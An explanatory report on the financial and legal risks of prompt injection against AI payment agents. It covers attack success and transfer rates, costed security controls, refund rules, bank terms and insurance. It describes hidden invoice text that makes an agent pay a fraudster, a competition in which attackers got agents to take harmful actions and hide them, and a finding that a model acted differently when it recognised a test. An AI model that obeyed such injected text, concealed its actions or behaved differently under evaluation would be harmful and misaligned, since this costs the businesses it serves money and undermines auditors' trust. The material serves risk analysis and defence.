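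Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's behavioural audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic linked the model's awareness of a test to a choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The audits did not measure prompt injection, and cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The finding is a reason to distrust test results somewhat, but an analyst cannot tell from it whether to raise or lower them.

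Benchmarks cannot predict how many hostile invoices a company will receive. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT) Standard* (2021) lists three influences on whether an attacker acts: the value of the target, the effort involved and the risk of getting caught. A criminal who gets one payment from an agent learns that the effort is low and will probably send more invoices. The number of attempts then rises with susceptibility, although the formula treats the two as separate inputs. Halving the agent's susceptibility could therefore reduce losses by more than half if it also led criminals to choose other targets.

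### Putting a price on controls

In *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025) used simulation to estimate financial losses from the results of attack tests. They built a question-answering service on a small DeepSeek model with about 1.5 billion parameters and gave it 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers to search.

An automated tool then ran five kinds of attack. All 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, as did all 160 injections hidden in retrieved text and all 500 typed injections. The other two kinds, meant to make the model repeat an attacker's text or produce particular failures, contributed little to the estimated loss.

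The researchers used Laplace's rule to estimate each attack's chance of success and simulated each attack 10,000 times. Whenever a simulated attack succeeded, the program drew a loss from an assumed range, which they based on IBM's figures for data breaches. For stolen personal data, the range ran from $5,000 to $500,000, with $50,000 as the most likely value. They repeated the process with three controls and compared the savings with the cost:

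**return on control = (expected loss without it − expected loss with it) / cost of the control**

| Set-up | Simulated expected loss | Reduction | Saving per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | $313,712 | | |
| Access control | $18,966 | 94% | $9.83 |
| Automatic removal of personal data | $134,425 | 57% | $5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails | $312,256 | 0.5% | $0.05 |

The access control stopped the service from retrieving the personal data. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails checked the model's answer just before the user received it. In the configuration the researchers tested, it stopped none of the data leaks or injections, though they suggest further tuning might help. The ranking fits David C's advice to limit what a deceived model can do. The dollar figures need much more caution.

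Moulton and colleagues tested only one model, and it failed almost every important test. A stronger model would have smaller losses to begin with, so any control would prevent less loss. They simulated access control by blocking everyone from the file of personal data, which made leaks from that file impossible. A real company has to give some people access, and its access rules may contain mistakes. The study included no payment agents, and more than half of the original loss came from leaked personal data.

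The savings per dollar depend heavily on two further choices. First, the researchers assumed that every control cost $30,000 a year, so the ranking reflects only how much each one reduced the loss. At $300,000, access control would have saved slightly less than it cost. Second, the $313,712 is the total loss from one attack of each kind, while the cost of a control is annual. The $9.83 is therefore a yearly return only if each kind of attack happens exactly once a year.

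Some of the remaining estimated loss comes from the small number of tests. With access control, all 50 attempts to extract personal data failed, but the simulation still estimated a $3,157 loss from that attack because Laplace's rule gives a success probability of 1/52 after 50 failures. If 500 attempts had all failed, this estimate would have been roughly a tenth as large.

The same formula works for the imaginary invoice agent. Suppose a recipient check costs £3,000 a year and reduces the expected loss from £9,600 to £1,212, saving about £2.80 for every pound spent. If the unprotected agent's susceptibility were 0.2%, not the assumed 1%, its expected loss would be only £1,920. The check would then save £708 on average, less than its cost, though the company might still want it as protection against one very large loss.

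### Where averages mislead

The invoice agent's expected loss is £9,600 a year, but no single year can cost that amount. If the 24 attempts are independent and each success costs £40,000, the possible years are:

| Loss in the year | Probability |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.6% |
| £40,000 | 19.0% |
| £80,000 | 2.2% |
| £120,000 or more | 0.2% |

The chance of at least one loss in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21.4%. Over five years it rises to about 70%, so a company could go several years without a loss and wrongly conclude that its agent was safe. Losses from the sales chatbot are far more predictable. If attempts are independent, the annual cost would be between about £820 and £1,180 in 19 years out of 20.

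A manager with £50,000 in reserve needs to know the chance of losing more than that, which is 2.4% in this example. The Open Group calls this kind of result a loss exceedance. It is often more useful than the average to a business that could not survive a bad year.

Differences in the size of payments can make the worst year much worse without changing the expected loss. Suppose 23 of the hostile invoices are for £10,000 each and the last is for £730,000. The average invoice is still £40,000 and the expected loss is still £9,600, but the company now has a 1% chance each year of losing £730,000 on one invoice. A cap on large payments would remove most of the expected loss while affecting only one of the 24 hostile invoices.

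Another error is to count attackers but use the success rate for a single attempt when each attacker tries repeatedly. VentureBeat reported success rates against Claude Opus 4.6 without extra safeguards of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. At those rates, 24 attackers would produce about four successes if each tried once, and about 19 if each tried up to 200 times. Multiplying all 4,800 attempts by 17.8% would give 854, which is far too high if the company stops each attacker after the first success. The analyst has to decide whether an "attempt" is one message or one attacker's whole campaign, and use that definition for both the count and the success rate.

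The calculations so far also assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently of the others. Suppose instead that a criminal sends the invoice agent the same hidden text in all 24 invoices, and that it either works every time or never works. With a 1% chance that it works, the expected loss is still £9,600. The chance of any loss falls from 21.4% to 1%, but if the text works, it costs £960,000 unless somebody notices in time to stop the later payments.

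The same thing can happen across companies. If a criminal sends one £40,000 invoice to each of 1,000 companies, and each has an independent 1% chance of paying, about ten will pay and the total loss will usually be between £160,000 and £640,000. If all the companies use the same model and their agents always succeed or fail together, there is a 99% chance that none of them pays and a 1% chance that they all pay and lose £40 million in total. Each company faces the same average loss of £400 in both cases, so none of them would see the difference in its own estimate.

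Real companies fall between these extremes, because their instructions, tools and payment checks differ. Evidence is mixed on how well attacks carry over from one model to another. Uchibeke replayed 2,809 attacks as full conversations without the payment check. Only 73 produced a forbidden payment on at least one of the 14 models, and none worked on more than five. A company that changed models would probably escape a particular attack, though it might be open to others.

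*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) found that some attacks transfer much more widely between models. In a public competition, 464 people made more than 271,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, they had to make an agent take a harmful action and conceal it. The attackers could see the whole conversation, and success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. Attacks that succeeded against the most robust models transferred to other models 44% to 81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones.

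The two results are compatible if most successful attacks exploit a weakness in one model and a few exploit a weakness that many models share. A low average success rate would then be poor evidence against a large simultaneous loss, because the rare attack that gets past a well-defended model may also work on many others.

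## Who bears the loss when a payment agent is deceived

The estimates for the invoice agent assumed that the company bears the whole loss. The company may recover some of the money from a bank, the agent's provider or an insurer. A refund usually depends on whether the customer authorised the payment or a fraudster tricked the customer into making it. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant payment rules before software could choose whom to pay, so neither description fits a payment by a deceived agent well.

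### A £900 invoice in Britain

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published in December 2026 by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Arzu Abbasova imagines a microbusiness whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice with hidden text that gives new bank details, and the agent pays the fraudster. The owner has not clicked on a malicious link or approved the payment. Suppose the invoice is for £900.

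UK law gives the owner two possible routes to a refund. The first applies if the owner did not consent to the payment, which makes it unauthorised under the Payment Services Regulations 2017. The bank must then normally refund all £900 by the end of the next business day. But a payer can consent in advance without approving each payment, so the bank can argue that the owner consented when setting up the agent.

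The owner could reply that this consent had limits. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to select recipients. If the owner told the agent to pay only the accounts on a supplier list, they have a good argument that a payment to a new account fell outside the consent. That argument is much weaker if they told it to pay whatever invoices came in.

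The bank may never have seen either instruction. The regulations require customers to give consent in the form they have agreed with the bank, such as a login and a passcode. If the agent used both correctly, the bank can argue that it received valid consent and that the owner's arrangements with the agent are not its concern.

The second route is for authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a criminal tricks the customer into making a payment. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse consumers, charities and microenterprises for these losses. A microenterprise has fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million. When the scheme began, it covered up to £85,000 per claim and the bank could deduct up to £100, so the owner would get back between £800 and £900.

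However, the rules require the fraudster to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer", and this fraudster manipulated only software. The owner's best argument is probably that if a bookkeeper had read the false invoice and paid it, few people would doubt that the fraudster had deceived the business, even if the owner knew nothing about it. The bank could answer that the law can treat an employee's mistaken belief as the employer's, but does not treat a program as having beliefs.

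In criminal law, the Fraud Act 2006 already covers false statements submitted to a "system or device", with or without human intervention. The sender of the hidden text could therefore be guilty of fraud even if no person read it. The reimbursement rules have no equivalent wording.

| How a bank or court classifies the payment | Refund on £900 |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised | £900 |
| Authorised, and deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the business | £800 to £900 |
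| Authorised, and only deceiving a person counts | Nothing under either route |

The last row shows the gap that concerns RUSI. But the owner can claim that the payment was unauthorised or, failing that, that it was APP fraud. If the bank refuses both claims, a microbusiness can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides what is fair and reasonable in the circumstances and so has more freedom than a court to treat the agent like a bookkeeper.

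Even if the APP rules apply, the bank can refuse to reimburse a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring its warnings. Many British banks check whether the name on an account matches the name the payer entered. If the agent receives a mismatch warning and pays anyway, it is unclear whether the owner has ignored the warning. A developer can avoid this problem by making the payment software stop and pass every such warning to a person.

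Larger companies have less protection. If the Hartley Paper customer that lost £40,000 had 50 employees, it could not use the APP scheme, and its contract with the bank might exclude some of the usual protections for unauthorised payments.

British bank contracts don't yet settle who bears the loss. Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026), an article by a web development agency, examined the terms of nine banks and accounts that small businesses use, and none mentioned outside AI agents. On 16 November the UK regulators for competition, finance, data and communications told ministers that they knew of several personal agents about to launch in the country.

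### Transfers and cards in the United States

Regulation E, a federal rule, gives American consumers some protection for electronic transfers. According to the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), a transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit, unless the consumer "furnished" that person with an access device. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* defines an access device to include a card, a code or any other means the consumer can use to start a transfer.

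A login given to an agent could easily fit that definition. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents American retail banks, warns that the usual limit on consumers' liability may not apply when agents are involved.

Much depends on who legally started the transfer. If the consumer did, using the agent as a tool, the transfer was authorised. If the agent's provider did, the bank can point out that the consumer gave the provider the login. The consumer has a much better case if the fraudster started the transfer by controlling the agent through hidden text, because the consumer gave the fraudster nothing.

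The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* give that third reading some support. They treat a transfer as unauthorised if a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing login details and then uses them to make the transfer. The comparison is imperfect because a fraudster who injects text into an agent's context never obtains the login details.

A consumer who wins this argument may still lose a little. *Mitigating Risks for Banks, Fintech Companies and Payment Processors* explains that the amount depends mainly on how soon the consumer reports the transfer and whether it involved an access device. For a stolen card or code, the limit is $50 if the consumer reports the theft within two business days of learning about it, and usually $500 after that. Consumers can lose more if they don't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of it appearing on a statement.

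State laws based on Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code cover most transfers from business accounts, which Regulation E does not protect. The bank and the company agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a code from a separate device. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company normally bears the loss, even if nobody there authorised the payment.

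The company can avoid that result by proving that the order did not come from anyone it trusted with payments, or from anyone who got in through its systems. That would be hard to prove if the company's own agent read its email and then used its login to send the order. Article 4A also generally lets the receiving bank rely on the account number unless it knows that the name and number don't match. In the Hartley Paper example, the bank could usually credit the attacker's account even though the order named Hartley.

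Credit cards protect consumers better, since federal law limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50. But a purchase is not unauthorised if whoever made it had apparent authority to use the card, and a shop could reasonably think that an agent with the customer's card details did. The customer might then have to pay the full price. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, reports that purchases through Meta's Muse agent averaged more than $200.

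A cardholder can also dispute a purchase if the goods never arrive or are not what the seller agreed to supply. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that debit cards come under Regulation E, so the grounds for a dispute differ. Neither kind of card helps much with a biased choice such as the $140 shoes, because the shopper approved the purchase and received what the agent ordered.

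### The position in the European Union

The EU's current rules on unauthorised payments are close to the British ones, because Britain based its 2017 regulations on an EU directive. The EU rules also depend on the payer's consent, so the same dispute about an agent's authority would arise. The directive gives customers no general right to a refund when a fraudster tricks them into paying.

In November 2025, EU lawmakers agreed on a new payment regulation that gives customers a right to a refund when a fraudster impersonates their own bank. A false invoice from a supplier would not qualify, whether a person or an agent read it.

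A separate EU rule may be more useful against diverted invoices. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check that the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. If a bank fails to check and the payment goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank may have to refund it. Hidden text could still make an agent ignore the warning, and companies can opt out of the check when they send payments in batches.

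### What the banks want

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB published principles for shopping agents. They warned that the technology was moving faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to a Reuters report carried by Tuoi Tre News, *Banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). The banks thought customers worried about agents that buy the wrong thing, overspend or pay a fraudster, and about where to turn for help afterwards.

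The banks also objected to agents that type card details directly into websites or steer users towards payment methods with weaker protection. They want sellers and banks to know when an agent is involved in a transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), they also want an auditable record of what the customer asked the agent to do.

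Such a record would help resolve many of the disputes above. It could show whether the owner of the microbusiness limited the agent to existing suppliers. The banks want it partly because they often have to pay the refund first and would like evidence that somebody else was responsible. They also earn fees on card purchases, which they lose if an agent chooses another way to pay. These interests do not make the warning wrong, but the banks may not want the same liability rules as their customers.

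The banks have another reason to be wary of agents, which could move customers' idle cash to accounts that pay more interest. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, cites an estimate from Apollo, an investment firm, that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits on which they pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. Agents that move deposits could cost a bank much more than agents that occasionally pay a fraudster.

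By mid-October, Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan were restricting outside agents' access to customer accounts. Bank of America told CNBC that it would keep its limits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for payments an AI system authorises. Albu reports that regulators privately welcomed the restrictions and that officials thought the law might need clarifying.

Some banks then tried to settle the question in their contracts. In November, Citi added a section to its online agreement covering customers who give an outside agent their login. It treats everything the agent does as authorised by the customer, even if the login later leaks to someone else. According to Digital Royalty, the section doesn't cover Citi's own agents. PNC and Citizens took a similar position that week. According to *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* (Collins, 2026), the message to customers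 is that they are on their own if an agent makes a mistake or gets hacked.

Terms like these may be weaker than they look, because the federal law behind Regulation E does not let consumers sign away its protections. A bank cannot make a payment made with a stolen login "authorised" just by saying so in a contract. Citi's clause is more likely to hold up where the agent makes the payment, because the law may already treat that payment as authorised. Citi's position is much harder to defend if a criminal uses a leaked login, since the customer never furnished it to the criminal.

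Regulators had begun to examine banks' terms for AI agents by early December, according to PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is considering whether major banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* expect litigation.

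### How card networks and agent providers responded

Five days before the six banks published their warning, Adams (2026) reported in *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard had released products to manage the risks of agents and were working with Ant International, a payments company, on a shared way to identify agents. Pizzolato (2026), in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?*, observes that payment companies were already moving ahead while the banks were calling for standards. Identifying an agent helps a shop reject impostors, but a genuine agent can still follow an attacker's instructions.

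OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched for some American subscribers on 13 November, deals with several of the banks' complaints. The user must approve each purchase, the agent pays with a substitute for the card number, and the service never needs a bank login. In its terms, however, OpenAI states that it "does not assume any liability" for the purchases, according to Digital Royalty.

Business customers also face limits on what they can recover. Hua and colleagues report that OpenAI's May 2025 business terms and Anthropic's June 2025 commercial terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions. Under such a cap, a company that pays $100 a month could recover at most $1,200, or 3% of a $40,000 loss, and a microbusiness that pays £20 a month could recover at most £240 of its £900 loss.

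A customer would also have to show that the provider was at fault before the cap mattered. The provider could answer that no model resists every injection and that the customer chose to let the agent pay without an allowlist. Many companies buy their agents from a software firm that uses OpenAI's or Anthropic's model, so their claim would be against that firm, which may have its own cap. A court can sometimes refuse to enforce an unreasonable limit in standard terms, but suing over £900 would rarely be worth the cost.

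At a conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS. The argument is good when the model is at fault, because a provider can see attacks on thousands of customers and train the model against them, which a small business cannot do. But the customer decides how much the agent can spend and whom it can pay. If providers had to cover every loss in full, they would need to charge careful customers for the risks that careless ones take, or bar their agents from making large payments.

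### Insurance for a deceived agent

A business might already have insurance that covers a diverted payment, but the four most relevant kinds of policy cover different losses.

| Policy | What it mainly covers | Likely difficulty after a prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Money stolen from the business | A low limit for payments the business made because of a deception, or a condition that staff must telephone the supplier first |
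| Cyber | Responding to a break-in, restoring data and paying claims from people affected | Hidden text in an ordinary email may not count as a break-in |
| Errors and omissions | Claims from clients over faulty professional work | The business's own stolen money is not a client's claim |
| AI-specific | Losses or claims caused by an AI system that performs badly | One theft may not show that the system fell below the agreed standard |

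Crime insurance may cover only part of a loss when employees are deceived into approving a payment. In the American case *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis*, decided in 2021, employees paid about $1 million to a fraudster who had posed as a supplier. The company's policy covered up to $1 million for fraudulent computer transfers, but only $100,000 for deception of its staff. The higher limit applied only to transfers made without the company's knowledge or consent. Because the employees had knowingly approved the payments, the company got $100,000.

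With an invoice agent, the company could argue that the higher limit should apply because none of its staff knew about the payment. The insurer would reply that the company consented in advance by giving the agent authority to pay. The dispute is almost the same as under the UK regulations, except that the company has to show an insurer, rather than a bank, that it did not consent.

The other case, *Medidata v. Federal Insurance* (2018), is more encouraging for policyholders. Fraudsters used code in their emails to make the company's email system display a colleague's name and picture, and staff sent them about $4.8 million. An appeals court held that the policy's computer fraud cover applied, because the code had manipulated the company's computer system. Hidden text that makes an agent redirect a payment arguably manipulates the system more directly. However, policy wording varies, and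 other courts have read similar cover more narrowly.

Errors and omissions insurance would be more useful to an accountant whose agent pays a fraudster from a client's account, since the client could claim against the accountant. It might also cover the agent's developer. But insurers have started to exclude AI from some of these policies. In 2025 the American insurer W. R. Berkley drafted an exclusion for claims connected with almost any use of AI.

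Specialist insurers have moved in the other direction. In the same year, Armilla, a start-up working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, began to offer cover for claims against companies whose AI tools underperform. The cover depends on how far a tool's performance has fallen from an initial standard. An agent that paid 99% of invoices correctly might meet its standard and still lose £40,000 on one of the others, so a buyer should ask whether the policy covers a single wrong payment. A company whose own money is at risk also needs to check that the policy covers its own losses as well as claims by others.

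### A deposit that pays when an agent breaks a promise

Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University propose a different kind of cover. The provider makes a specific promise, such as never to pay anyone outside an approved list, and puts money into an escrow on a blockchain before anyone uses the agent. A user who proves that the agent broke the promise receives a fixed sum. They call this "verifiable agent insurance", but it works more like a security deposit, since the provider's own money pays the claims and no insurer spreads the risk.

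While the agent works, software records its tool calls and any approvals from the user. The provider keeps the full record. The software sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record after each entry and periodically puts fingerprints on the blockchain, so that nobody can secretly alter the record.

A user who suspects a broken promise files a claim and pays a bond. The provider then has three days to send the record to an independent verifier. The verifier checks the record against the fingerprints and applies the rule in the promise. If the agent broke the rule, the escrow pays the user and returns the bond. Otherwise the provider gets the bond. The user also wins if the provider misses the deadline or sends a record that doesn't match, which removes the provider's incentive to withhold evidence.

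The researchers tested the rules on recorded runs from three benchmarks. They first used the records the test software normally produced, then added clearer records of things like the user's consent.

| | Ordinary records | Better records |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation that the system detected | 451 of 709 (63.6%) | 566 of 709 (79.8%) |
| Runs without a violation that it wrongly flagged | 20 of 298 (6.7%) | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

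The overall detection rate combines very different results. On AgentDojo, where the violations were successful prompt injections, the system detected 94.4% with one model and 91.9% with the other. On a customer service benchmark, it initially detected only 16% to 19%, mostly because users had given or refused consent in ordinary conversation. Better records raised that to between 58% and 63%.

The AgentDojo result is probably too optimistic for a real company, because Hua and colleagues knew the attackers' goals when they wrote some of the promises. One promise banned messages containing the exact phishing link used in the test. A provider would not know a criminal's link in advance, though it could still promise to pay only approved recipients. That promise would cover the microbusiness's £900 payment, but not a biased choice like the $140 shoes.

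False positives would cost the provider money. Suppose a dishonest user files claims at random on runs where the agent did nothing wrong, and the system wrongly upholds 7.4% of them. With a payout of $1,000, the user would profit on average if the bond were less than about $80. A user who could predict the system's mistakes would do better. Users may also deliberately inject text to make the agent break a promise. The researchers allow claims in these cases because they hold that an agent should keep its promises whatever a user types.

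The payout is also fixed in advance, so it may be much smaller than the loss. If the escrow runs out, later claims have to wait until the provider adds more money or recovers the payout from a rejected claim. One injection that worked against many users of the same agent could produce hundreds of valid claims in a day, and a deposit large enough to pay them all might cost more than the provider earns from the agent.
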